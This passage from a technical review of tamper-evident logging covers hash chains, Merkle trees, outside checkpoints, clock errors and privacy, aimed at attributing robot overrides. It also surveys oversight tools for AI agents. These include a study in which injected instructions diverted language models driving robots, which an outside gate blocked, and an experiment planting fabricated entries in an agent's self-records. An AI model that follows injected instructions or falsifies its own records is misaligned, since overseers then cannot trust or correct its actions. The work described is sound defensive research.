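An intruder usually wants to delete the most recent entries, because they record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack, and showed in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) that earlier methods don't reliably detect it. The intruder at the console can delete the last three entries and keep the first two with their codes, which are still valid. He can't add a valid third entry or closing entry, because A₃ is gone, so the deletion is detected if the log has to continue. But if he also disables the machine, the log looks as though the machine failed just after 14:02. The trusted machine can distinguish the two cases only if it has a count of the entries to expect.

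Bellare and Yee's method ends each period with an entry that gives the number of entries in it. Ma and Tsudik say it has the same weakness, and an intruder could presumably delete that entry along with the others. Their own remedy replaces the separate codes with one running tag:

μᵢ = hash(μᵢ₋₁, MAC(Aᵢ, Lᵢ))

The machine combines the code for each new entry with the previous tag, then erases the old tag, the individual code and the key. After five entries, the only tag it holds is μ₅. To pass off the first two entries as the whole log, the intruder would need μ₂, which he can't compute from μ₅. The machine also reports the start of each log to the trusted machine, so nobody can delete the whole log and claim it never existed. A closing entry shows that the log ended normally.

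If one entry has changed, a single tag shows investigators only that verification has failed for the entire log, not which entry is wrong. Keeping the individual codes would identify the entry, but anyone could then combine the first two codes into a valid tag for a shorter log, because the method of combining them is public. Ma and Tsudik developed an extension that prevents this while letting the machine keep the individual codes.

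Ma and Tsudik found that a convenient way of checking Schneier and Kelsey's logs can pass an altered log. An investigator who reads the log on the console can verify the chain values and ask the trusted machine to check only the final code. Suppose an intruder broke in at 14:30, changed the 14:07 entry, recalculated the chain values and left the old codes unchanged. The intruder can produce valid codes for everything after the break-in, so the final code passes. The trusted machine finds the mismatch only when it receives the log and checks the code on every entry. With the public-key version of Ma and Tsudik's method, anyone can check the whole log without a trusted machine.

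### Trees and short proofs

Another line of work began in 1991 with *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, in which Haber and Stornetta proposed procedures that make it infeasible to back-date or forward-date a document, even with the time-stamping service's help. One procedure links the documents' hashes in a chain, which makes it infeasible to insert anything into it later. The documents themselves stay private.

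Checking a long chain takes a lot of data. To show that the 14:07 entry belongs to a chain ending in a particular value, the keeper has to supply everything added after it. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach replaced the chain with a tree in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their tree builds on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single hash, called the root, remains.

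A toy tree can use the first four entries from the table, with hashes 20, 13, 18 and 15. To combine two numbers, multiply the left one by three, add the right one and keep the last two digits:

20 and 13 give 73

18 and 15 give 69

73 and 69 give 88, the root

To give an inclusion proof, which shows that the 14:07 entry is in this log, the keeper supplies the entry and two other numbers, 15 and 73. A checker who already has the root works out the entry's hash, 18, and combines it with 15 to get 69. She then combines 73 with 69 to get 88, which matches the root. If the keeper had changed operator 4 to operator 6, the hash would be 20 and the result 94. With a real hash function, the keeper can't find other numbers that would make the altered entry's result match the root.

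Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. For a million entries it needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes, where a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The warehouse company could therefore easily prove to Dana that the log contains a particular entry without showing her what her colleagues did that day.

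A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. When the log had only two entries, its root was 73. Someone who kept that number and now receives the root 88 needs just one more number from the keeper, 69, because 73 and 69 give 88. She then knows that the first two entries are unchanged, even though she hasn't seen any of them. The proof takes a few more hashes when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree, but it stays short.

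Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates that Treitz modelled, uses the same ideas. It standardised hash trees, signed roots and a way to check that successive roots are consistent (Beshane, 2026, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*).

These proofs only help if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the log's keeper knows nobody will check an entry, it can alter that entry without being caught, so the log isn't tamper-evident. A warehouse that buys a tamper-evident log therefore also needs someone whose job is to audit it.

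### Checkpoints that outsiders keep

A dishonest keeper can maintain two versions of the log, each with its own tree and signed root. The keeper could show the insurer a version in which operator 4 lifted the limit, and show the injured worker's lawyer one in which operator 6 did. Every proof passes against the root of its own version, so neither reader can detect the fraud alone. If they compare roots for the same number of entries, they will find two different roots, both signed by the keeper, which is strong evidence against the keeper.

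Outsiders need checkpoints to make this comparison. Crosby and Wallach require whoever submits an event to pass the new signed root to auditors immediately. The auditors then compare the roots they receive and demand consistency proofs. Some auditor must check each root, though not every auditor has to, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. A witness who demands a consistency proof with each new root will notice a rewritten log at the next checkpoint, while one who only stores the roots will not notice until someone produces a conflicting root.

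Alternatively, the keeper can publish its checkpoints where everybody sees the same thing. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) describes Surety, a company that has run a chain based on Haber and Stornetta's work since 1995. A 2018 photograph shows Haber with the then-current hash circled in a copy of the New York Times. If Surety altered an earlier part of the chain, the later hashes would no longer match those already printed in the newspaper.

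In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a logging system for AI agents that publishes its roots on a public blockchain. They think using a blockchain is justified mainly when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit, and a time-stamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper for parties with an agreed auditor. The warehouse company, the union and the insurer already know one another, so each could receive the checkpoints by email.

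Schneier and Kelsey suggest that several machines could also act as witnesses for one another. Each regularly sends its current chain value to the others, which enter it in their own logs. To alter an old entry on one machine without being detected, someone would then have to alter the logs of all the others too. This adds little protection if one company controls all the machines, but two competing warehouses could do it for each other.

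#### The time before the next checkpoint

If the keeper sends a checkpoint every hour on the hour, someone can remove the 14:07 entry before 15:00 without contradicting any checkpoint, because the 14:00 checkpoint doesn't cover it. Suppose the company learns that a worker is injured and, at 14:40, deletes the entry and recalculates the tree. The 15:00 checkpoint will cover the shortened log, and every later proof will pass.

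A checkpoint every minute would reduce this period from 53 minutes to less than one. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that more frequent checkpoints add overhead but shorten the period in which tampering goes undetected. They also warn that an operator may deliberately delay a checkpoint. Outsiders should therefore expect checkpoints at fixed times and ask why if one is late, particularly after an accident.

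For overrides, the warehouse could almost eliminate the gap by making the robot's controller wait to lift a limit until an outside witness has confirmed receiving the hash of the log entry. On a working network this takes a fraction of a second. For a stop, the controller should halt the robot first and send the entry afterwards.

Beshane explains that a system that responds before saving a record can't guarantee that the record will survive an immediate crash. If the power fails just after someone presses stop, the robots halt, but the log may have no trace of the command. His prototype at least returns a signed receipt for each decision, which states whether the system had finished saving the record.

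The holder of a receipt can later demand the matching log entry and expose the log's keeper if the entry is missing. But someone who hopes the entry will disappear has no reason to produce the receipt. If only Dana has the receipt for an override she gave recklessly, she may never produce it, so the insurer or the union should also get a copy.

A checkpoint contains only a hash, so if the company destroys the log entries, the witness can show that a log existed but can't recover its contents. A witness who also keeps an encrypted copy of the entries would solve this.

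### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

The safeguards described so far protect entries that somebody wrote, but they do not reveal an override that never reached the log. Accountants have long distinguished these two problems. Zhao notes that the international auditing standard ISA 315 separates whether recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded.

Zhao shows that better cryptography can't close this gap, using a simple model with two kinds of record keeper. The audited party writes its own log, which it may sign, and can leave out events but never invents them. An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. An auditor applies a rule to the available records to reach one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never leads to a verdict of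 "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Take the claim that a person with the right permission approved every override on 3 March. Imagine two histories of that day:

- In the first, operators lifted limits three times, each time with permission, and the log has three entries.
- In the second, the same three overrides happened, but a technician also lifted a limit without permission, using a service switch inside a robot. The company left this out, so the log has the same three entries.

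The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but both histories leave identical logs, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". The same problem arises with approvals that only an AI agent records.

Zhao shows in general that no sound rule can conclude that the claim is supported if a further violation could have happened without changing the independent records the auditor reads. It follows that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints don't help if they cover only the entries that the audited party submits. An omitted override changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoints made from them, so everything verifies whether or not the override happened.

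Assuming that the audited party never invents entries favors that party, because a real company might invent some, which would make its log weaker evidence. A better objection is that Zhao requires a rule that is never wrong, while investigators usually accept a high probability. An inspector could lift limits on a few robots at random and check whether the log records all those overrides. If it records fifty out of fifty, she has good reason to think that the company doesn't omit ordinary overrides. But the test reveals little about an override that preceded an injury, because the company would have a special reason to omit it.

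Incomplete logs are still useful. An auditor can contradict the claim that no unauthorised override occurred by finding a single override in the log, provided that a complete and independent record of permissions contains none that covers it. To support the claim, she needs independent records that would have shown any unauthorised override. An investigator checking whether one entry is genuine needs much less evidence than an auditor certifying a whole day.

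### Matching the log against another record

The remedy is a second record that the log keeper doesn't write. In the warehouse, the robot's controller could keep its own account of the commands it receives. An investigator then matches the two records in both directions:

| Console log | Controller's record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Same override | The console sent the command and the controller received it |
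| No override | Override | The console log is incomplete, or the command came by another route |
| Override | No override | The command never arrived, the controller's record is incomplete, or someone invented the console entry |
| No override | No override | Nobody gave the command, or both records missed it |

If the console log has three overrides and the controller's record has four, the investigator knows that something is missing but doesn't yet know who gave the fourth command. The controller may have recorded only that the command arrived from the console, and the missing entry may be the one with the operator's signature. The warehouse should therefore make the controller store the whole signed command, including its one-time number, instead of noting only that a limit changed.

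The second record must also be independent. If the warehouse company's own technicians can edit both the console log and the controller's record, a match between the two proves little. The robot manufacturer could keep the controller's record. It may be a defendant too, but it would like to show that a person lifted the limit, while the warehouse company may prefer to blame a faulty robot. Because their interests conflict, neither is likely to help the other hide an override.

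A record of effects can reveal commands sent by an unmonitored route. Robot 2's normal limit is 0.5 metres per second. If its wheel sensors recorded 2 metres per second at 14:07 and neither the console log nor the controller's record contains an override, then someone used another route or the limit failed. If the technician used the service switch to drive the robot above its limit, the sensors would record the excess speed.

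Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not aim for a complete record, because its recorder cannot capture an action that bypasses it. As future work, they suggest routing every command through a gateway inside a trusted execution environment, where the hardware would prove to outsiders which software the gateway was running. This would make it harder for an operator to switch off recording, but it wouldn't reveal a command sent outside the gateway, so someone would still have to inspect the robots for service switches.

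### Clock errors at the change of shift

Hash chains and trees fix the order of the entries, but they don't establish when anything happened. In Beshane's prototype, the calling software supplies the times and user identities. The prototype records them without checking them, so an entry with the wrong time can still have a valid signature.

A clock error of ten minutes seldom matters in the middle of a shift, but near a handover it can cause an override to be attributed to the wrong person. If the console's clock may be up to ten minutes fast or slow, the override recorded at 14:07 could have happened at any time from 13:57 to 14:17. Eli's key wasn't valid yet at 13:57, and Dana's no longer worked at 14:17. With three handovers a day, the shift is uncertain for entries recorded during a total of 60 minutes each day. If the clock is never wrong by more than a second, that total falls to six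 seconds.

The order of the entries can settle some questions even if the clock is wrong. In the five-entry log, Eli (operator 6) signs in before the limit on robot 2 changes, so the console had registered his sign-in by the time the log received the override. If the limit had changed before he signed in, he could have lifted it only with someone else's credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that when events happen at nearly the same moment, the log may show only the order in which the recorder observed them. A difference of a few milliseconds between Dana's command and Eli's shouldn't decide who acted first.

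A witness with an accurate clock can expose a larger error that the log alone would not reveal. Suppose the console's clock is ten minutes fast, so it records the override at 14:07 when the true time is 13:57. The checkpoint that the witness receives at 14:00 already covers that entry. This would be impossible if the console's clock were right, so the investigator knows that the override happened before the handover.

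The warehouse should also log every clock correction as a separate entry that includes its size. If a technician sets a fast clock back ten minutes at 16:00 without recording it, an investigator who tests the clock the next day will find it accurate and trust the wrong times logged before the correction. Clock errors also make it harder to match two records. The console might show one override at 14:07:12 while the controller shows two, at 14:07:09 and 14:07:14. The investigator would need the one-time number in each command to tell which of the two matches the console's entry.

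### Keeping names private

A log that names people also records where they were, how fast they worked and what mistakes they made. Staff may reasonably object if every manager, auditor and witness can read it. But outsiders can verify the log without reading its entries.

Schneier and Kelsey compute each chain value from the encrypted entry:

Kᵢ = hash("Encryption Key", Wᵢ, Aᵢ)

Yᵢ = hash(Yᵢ₋₁, Lᵢ encrypted with Kᵢ, Wᵢ)

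Wᵢ is the type of entry, such as "override" or "sign-in", and Kᵢ is the key that encrypts that entry. The union can check the whole chain without any of these keys. If an investigator needs to read the entry for the override at 14:07, the trusted machine gives her the key for that entry alone. She can't derive the authentication key Aᵢ from it, so reading an entry doesn't let her forge one. The trusted machine can also limit each reader to certain types of entry. If a reader requests an override's key by claiming the entry is a sign-in, the key he gets won't decrypt the entry.

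In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, the company can disclose three log entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. The auditor decrypts each disclosed entry and checks that its hash matches the one in the tree, so the company can't pretend that the entry names someone else. The company could still disclose only the entries that help its case, but the auditor can see that other entries exist. If eleven of those between 14:00 and 14:15 remain secret, she can ask a court to order their release.

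Each entry's key is derived from a key for the whole batch. Anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read every entry in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise selective disclosure only when the operator cooperates with the audit.

Replacing names with hashes does not by itself hide them. Beshane warns that a hash doesn't conceal a value with few possibilities. If only five people can lift a limit, anyone can hash all five names and see which result matches the entry. Adding a long random number to each name before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret until the investigation.

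Encryption also helps if the company has to erase old personal data. The company can destroy an entry's key and leave the encrypted entry in place, so the chain or tree still verifies. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the company must also destroy or replace the batch key, because anyone who has it can recreate the entry's key. They say that whether destroying keys satisfies European data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. Crosby and Wallach describe another method, in which the log's keeper deletes old entries under agreed rules and proves that it deleted nothing else.

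If the company alone holds the keys, it can also destroy evidence by erasing them. After an accident, the warehouse could claim that it had erased the key to the 14:07 entry under its normal privacy policy. The warehouse should therefore give the union or the insurer a sealed copy of each key, to be destroyed only after the period for bringing claims ends.

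## Tests and measurements of logging systems

A log can fail in use even when a proof shows that nobody can secretly alter it. The computer may drop entries when too many events arrive at once, or lose the newest ones when the power fails. An intruder may also reach an entry before the software has protected it. Researchers have measured some of these problems, but on test machines with artificial workloads rather than in control rooms.

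### Protecting an operating system's log

An operating system can log system calls, the requests programs make to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. On the warehouse console, such a log could help show which program sent the command to lift the limit on robot 2, and under which account it ran.

Log entries usually wait in a queue before the computer writes them to disk. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) call the delay between an event and its logging the "tamper window". An intruder who gains full control of the machine during this window can change or remove the record of how they got in, as earlier researchers demonstrated in practice.

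Designers have tried to close the window with hardware and with cryptography. HardLog sends entries as they occur to a separate device that doesn't allow rewriting. This protects the entries well, but waiting for the device slows the computer considerably under heavy load, and most cloud servers don't have such a device. KennyLoggings needs only software. It immediately computes a message authentication code for each entry. This adds 5 per cent to storage and 40 per cent to running time. But it stores the codes unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder may be able to cut off the end of the log undetected. QuickLog2 saves space by combining all the codes into one tag, but this tag, like Ma and Tsudik's running tag, doesn't show which entry has changed.

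Zhao and colleagues built a system called Nitro, which keeps a single running tag but can narrow down where a change occurred. For each new entry it computes

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(Kᵢ, Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the entry, Kᵢ a key that Nitro uses only once and then overwrites, and Tᵢ the tag. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits by writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Nitro also occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the tag. Suppose it does so after every 100 entries, and an intruder alters entry 730. The auditor recalculates the tags and finds that the copy saved after entry 700 matches but the one saved after entry 800 doesn't. She can trust the first 700 entries and look for the change in the next 100.

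Nitro computes the code for each log entry inside the kernel, the central part of the operating system, as the event occurs. It does this without changes to the kernel itself by using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs there. Each processor core has its own key and tag, which lets the test machine's 36 logical cores sign entries in parallel. These secrets total 1.2 kilobytes, compared with about 3.2 megabytes for KennyLoggings, so there is less for an intruder to steal. A compact format also shrinks the average entry in one benchmark from 850 bytes to 24.

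The proof assumes that the attacker can't read the kernel's secrets or take full control until Nitro has signed the entries that record the attack. The auditor uses a trusted machine and knows the starting secret. Nitro therefore has the same weakness as the older methods with evolving keys if the warehouse company itself is the suspect.

| System | Protection | Delay before protection | Cost, according to Zhao and colleagues |
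|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | None after an intruder takes control | Short, but not eliminated | More copying of data than Nitro |
| HardLog | Device that doesn't allow rewriting | Closed by hardware | Special hardware and waiting time |
| KennyLoggings | A code for each entry | Closed by immediate signing | 5 per cent more storage, 40 per cent more running time |
| QuickLog2 | One tag for all entries | Closed by immediate signing | 15.9 to 895.1 per cent of the workload's processor time |
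| Nitro | Running tag with encrypted copies | Closed by immediate signing | 2 to 25 times better than rival systems |

In QuickLog2's worst result, the computer spent almost nine seconds on logging for every second of useful work. Nitro's advantage was 10- to 25-fold in stress tests and 2- to 10-fold in workloads closer to ordinary use. A variant that discards redundant entries reduced the overhead by a further 34 per cent on average. Such filters are risky in a control room, because two stop commands a second apart may look redundant but could come from different people.

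Lost entries matter more here than speed. Nitro lost almost none, while the other systems lost between 31 and 98 per cent under the same conditions. When Zhao and colleagues simply added their cryptography to eAudit, its overhead rose about sixfold and its losses about 35-fold. A company that adds protection to an existing log could therefore end up with fewer entries.

The effect of a lost entry also depends on when the computer loses it. If the computer drops the entry before signing it, the remaining log still passes every check. If it drops the entry afterwards, the check fails just as it would if someone had deleted the entry, so an honest company may look guilty.

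A log used only for stops and overrides would never face loads like these. Even at 40 overrides a shift, the warehouse would record only 120 a day. But if the console records commands only in the general system log, a fault that sets off thousands of alarms could fill the queue just as someone presses stop, and the command might not be recorded. The warehouse should give commands their own log with reserved space. It could then flood the console with alarms and check that every command still reaches the log.

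### A flight recorder for AI agents

The Agent Flight Recorder, described by Bindschaedler and colleagues, is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. It records each action of an AI agent in eight fields: the proposed action, the rules checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information used, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. The approval field holds the approver's identity, the time and the prompt that the approver saw. Storing the prompt could show whether an operator who approved a command for robot 2 was looking at a screen that displayed robot 12. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that in real use this field should contain a signature tied to the specific action, because a name typed into a log is weak evidence of who approved it.

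The tests assume an attacker who takes over the agent's computer and then tampers with the existing log. Each kind of change was made at ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial events. The columns below add one layer of protection at a time, and each cell shows how many of the ten changes were detected.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Hash tree added | Published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
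| Edit an entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder entries | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Present a conflicting version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both changes that the hash chain missed affected the last entry. None of the configurations raised a false alarm. Each cell comes from a single run that would give the same result if repeated, so the scores show that the program works as designed but don't estimate how often it would catch a real intruder. For example, an intruder who deletes the newest entries can be detected only if another machine has a copy of them.

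The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, about 27 more than the 20.3 for a plain log, though Bindschaedler and colleagues describe it as adding about 48. The slowest 1 per cent of events took around 30 milliseconds, because every hundredth event closed a batch and the computer prepared the batch's root for publication on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a finished product would prepare the root in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, so 120 overrides a day would take up about 22 megabytes a year.

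Batches of 100 suit a busy agent better than a control room. An agent that acts once a second fills a batch in 100 seconds. At 120 overrides a day, the warehouse would take 20 hours to fill one, so the company might not publish the root covering the 14:07 override until the next morning. The company could instead publish a root for every override. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume for a low-cost blockchain, each publication would cost about a quarter of a cent, or roughly $100 a year for all the warehouse's overrides. On the main Ethereum blockchain, this would cost about 3,000 times as much.

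The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one staged incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. The comparison is biased toward the new system, since Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and compared it with a very basic log. Even so, an investigator looking for every override approved under Dana's name would rather search an approver field than read through free text.

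Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial events. To check the timing on real data, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five recordings of a coding agent at work. None of the 38 events in those recordings was a human approval or a delegation. The approvals in the main test came from a program that generates random events, so nobody could have disputed who gave them.

### Acknowledging a command before or after saving it

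When an operator gives a command, the console can respond immediately and save the log entry afterwards, or wait until the entry is safely stored. Beshane measured the difference with a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a fixed rule. He had published an earlier paper on the system, and he concedes that the software released with it did not reproduce its performance claims. The new version therefore came with a test plan fixed in advance, covering 720 runs of 1,000 measured requests each. These are the results for the main condition, with four streams of requests on one Apple computer:

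| What the system does before it responds | Median time | Slowest 1 per cent | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the rule only | 0.001 ms | Over 0.003 ms | 1.7 million |
| Also writes and signs an entry, without waiting for safe storage | 0.14 ms | Over 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Also waits for safe storage | 16 ms | Over 30 ms | About 240 |

Waiting for safe storage made the response about 113 times slower. Much of that time was spent queueing, because the prototype saves entries one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait was about 4 milliseconds with one stream of requests and 32 milliseconds with eight. A control room with two operators would seldom have a queue.

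Even a 32-millisecond delay is negligible for an override. With a working disk, as in these measurements, the delay also seems tolerable for a stop. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels about 3 centimetres in 16 milliseconds, less than it would cover while a person reacts to the danger. But if the disk is full or failing, the wait may never end. Beshane's prototype also stops accepting new requests after a failed write, to avoid leaving a gap in the record. That rule is sensible for overrides, but if it were applied to stops, a broken disk could disable the stop button.

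So the robot should halt first, however fast the log usually is, even though a power failure could then erase the entry. Pressing the stop button may itself cause that failure if it cuts power to the machine that holds the log. A small battery for the logging computer would be a cheap remedy. The warehouse's controller could also issue signed receipts like Beshane's, one marked "not yet saved" as the robot halts and a second when the entry is safe. If only the first exists, an investigator knows that a stop occurred and that its entry may have been lost in a crash.

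"Safely stored" here means that the operating system reported a successful write to the local disk. The benchmark measured how long that takes, not how many entries survive a power cut.

### A log attached to a robot's permissions

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) studied robots that take instructions from a language model. In their example, a hospital robot taking medicine to room 101 reads a notice saying that deliveries now go to room 103. The new route is physically safe, but nobody with authority approved it. In their design, an operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and an expiry time. A gate outside the language model then checks each proposed action against the mission, and a separate gate checks physical safety.

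The authorisation gate writes every decision to a log, with the hash

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ mid ‖ i ‖ aᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ dᵢ ‖ eᵢ)

Here ‖ joins the items, mid identifies the mission, and i is the entry's number. The other items are the action, the robot's state, the time, the decision and a hash of the supporting evidence, which includes the reason for the decision and the source of each instruction. The log keeps refusals as well as approvals, so an investigator could see, for example, that someone had tried to lift a limit three times before succeeding. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend that a high-risk site send the latest hash to an outside service after every privileged action.

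The record also specifies which authorities approved a risky action and whether they signed individually or through a threshold signature. An ordinary threshold signature does not identify its signers, so only individual signatures could reliably show who approved the action.

AuthGuard-R blocks ordinary actions when a signature is invalid, a field is missing or its own software fails, but stopping is an exception. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as halting, releasing a dangerous force or calling for help. This removes the delay of asking for permission, but nobody has to sign at the moment of the stop, so the log might record an authorised halt without recording who asked for it.

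In 240 trials, Chepuri and Srivastava tried to divert two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, from their signed missions. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all of them. The results ranged from 11 out of 60 trials for Claude with fixed attacks to 50 out of 60 for Qwen. This supports the decision to keep permissions outside the model. The trials didn't involve a physical robot, and Chepuri and Srivastava leave testing in a simulator or with a robot's control software to later work.

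These trials tested whether the gate blocks bad actions, not whether its log is reliable afterwards. The evidence on the log is a proof and sixteen unit tests (small checks of individual parts of the program), some of which cover the log's integrity. The proof assumes that the gate writes correct records. It also assumes that an attacker may completely control the language model but never obtains the operator's signing key, so it doesn't cover a borrowed key.

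During development, the gate mistakenly accepted an order to return to base because the signed mission lacked the condition that the battery must be low. Once the mission included that condition, the gate refused the same order. A log entry for the first decision would have accurately shown a valid authorisation, although the person who signed the mission had never meant to allow the action.

### Entries that are false from the start

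The Agent Flight Recorder detected every change in its test, but the test only included changes made after the recorder had protected the entry. Zhao, who wrote the study of claims about AI agents, briefly describes a preprint with a very different result, *Hearsay*, by Dai and others. The experiment injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the record that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that record flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

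This agrees with Zhao's proof that integrity doesn't give completeness. The experiment also covers invented entries, which the model behind the proof leaves out.

The outside log's perfect score on 28 cases would support a detection rate of at least about 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, if those cases were a random sample of all possible false entries. Injected cases are seldom random, because experimenters choose them. An outside log can also expose only what passes through it, so before relying on one, the warehouse company should try every known route to the robot, including the service switch, to see which ones leave an entry.

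### How few agent systems protect their records

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, compared earlier work on AI agents, including safety tests, monitoring tools and audit frameworks. They found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. One of the works they describe does chain its records with hashes, but it covers the training and release of a model rather than the actions of an agent in use. They rank the protection of a log on a four-level scale:

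- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: signatures let outsiders verify entries without relying on the original system.

The scale helps a buyer understand what a supplier means by a secure log, but a higher level isn't always safer. If the warehouse company holds the signing key, it can rewrite a level 3 log and sign it again. A level 1 log on write-once discs in the insurer's safe would be harder for the company to rewrite. The scale has no level for a checkpoint held by an outsider, and it doesn't measure whether events are missing, which Nian and colleagues treat separately.

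They point out that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, the log can't show whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it has. This applies directly to attribution. If the warehouse requires a supervisor to approve each override but its log has no field for the approver, even a million perfectly signed entries can't show whether supervisors approved the overrides.

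Protection can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's commands before they run and can pass doubtful ones to a human reviewer. It signs its records and links them with hashes, which puts it at level 3. Over 1,000 commands, the checking and communication took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and the slowest 1 per cent took over 23 milliseconds. Human review will take far longer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless commands. Nian and colleagues rate it as only partly able to attribute responsibility, because it records the program that carried out a command and the session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the command.

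They also describe a method for finding out who did what after a log has gone missing. It hides statistical patterns in the text that each AI agent writes, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the experimenters removed all identifying information, this fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, though the comparison methods attributed at most about 4 per cent correctly. No similar method can help with Dana and Eli, because an override is a single short command that looks the same whoever gives it.

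### Testing whether the log names the right person

None of these studies tested whether an investigator could work out which of two people at one console gave a command. Their attackers alter entries, overload the computer or mislead an AI agent. Beshane's prototype doesn't check who the user is. Chepuri and Srivastava explicitly exclude malicious operators and the physical theft of keys. A system could therefore get a perfect score in any of these tests and still record all of Eli's commands under Dana's name.

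A direct test would not be hard to design. Volunteers could work in pairs at a copy of the warehouse console, with a hidden record of who gives each command. Some would forget to log out, borrow a token at the handover or approve a command on a screen that displays the wrong robot. Investigators who had seen none of this would receive only the logs, and for each command would name a person or say they couldn't tell. The researchers would count wrong names separately from undecided cases, since a wrong name could get an innocent operator fired. A second group would get only the shift roster, so that the researchers could measure how much the logs add.

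If investigators wrongly named no one in a test of 300 commands, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. All 300 commands should come from difficult moments such as handovers, because almost any log would look accurate if tested on commands from an operator alone in the room.

Even a good laboratory trial would not measure how often staff borrow each other's tokens, because the researchers set that rate. In a real control room, it depends on how busy the staff are, how much they trust one another and how long it takes to sign in. The value of a signature as evidence depends on this rate, so researchers need to measure it by observing people at work.

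## Surveys, access records and experiments with operators

A signature from Dana's key is weaker evidence that Dana acted the more often operators use each other's credentials. Hospitals are a good place to look for figures on this, because their staff open patient records under personal logins, often in a hurry.

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, ran an anonymous online survey of Hebrew-speaking medical staff. They emailed it to colleagues and posted it in Facebook groups during 2014. They asked respondents whether anyone had ever shared a password with them, because a direct question about sharing their own might have made them feel guilty. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (74 per cent) said yes, including all 45 residents (doctors training in a specialty) but only 38 of the 66 nurses.

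The true share could be much lower. Hassidim and colleagues estimate that about 2,500 people saw the survey, so only 12 per cent answered, and people who had borrowed a password may have been more interested in answering. If nobody else among the 2,500 had borrowed one, the share would be 9 per cent. The survey also counts borrowers rather than lenders, and one doctor could have given her password to a dozen students.

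Even if the 74 per cent figure were right, an investigator couldn't use it to judge how likely Eli was to use Dana's token at 14:07. The figure covers a whole career, but the investigator needs the share of commands that people give with someone else's credential. The 171 respondents who gave a number had received an average of 4.75 credentials each, but a student might have used a borrowed password once or every day for a month.

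People seem to admit less in person. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a study based on hospital interviews, most interviewees denied sharing login details, and the researchers never observed it. But five members of the support team said it happened. One physician described a busy doctor who is asked by phone whether a patient may have a drug and tells the caller to just fix it. If the caller then uses the doctor's login, the order is recorded under the doctor's name, even though the doctor agreed to it without seeing it.

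Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts for its 2014 report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* and found that staff in two of them had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. All four trusts had written procedures on personal logins, so an investigator shouldn't treat a company's rule against sharing logins as evidence that nobody shares them.

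### Why staff borrow a login

Much of the borrowing that Hassidim and colleagues found began when employers didn't give people the access their work required. The table shows the share of each group that gave each reason, with the share among all other respondents in brackets.

| Group | "I had no account" | "My permissions were too narrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% (28%) | 56% (25%) |
| Interns | 83% (33%) | 69% (24%) |
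| Nurses | 10% (61%) | 15% (45%) |

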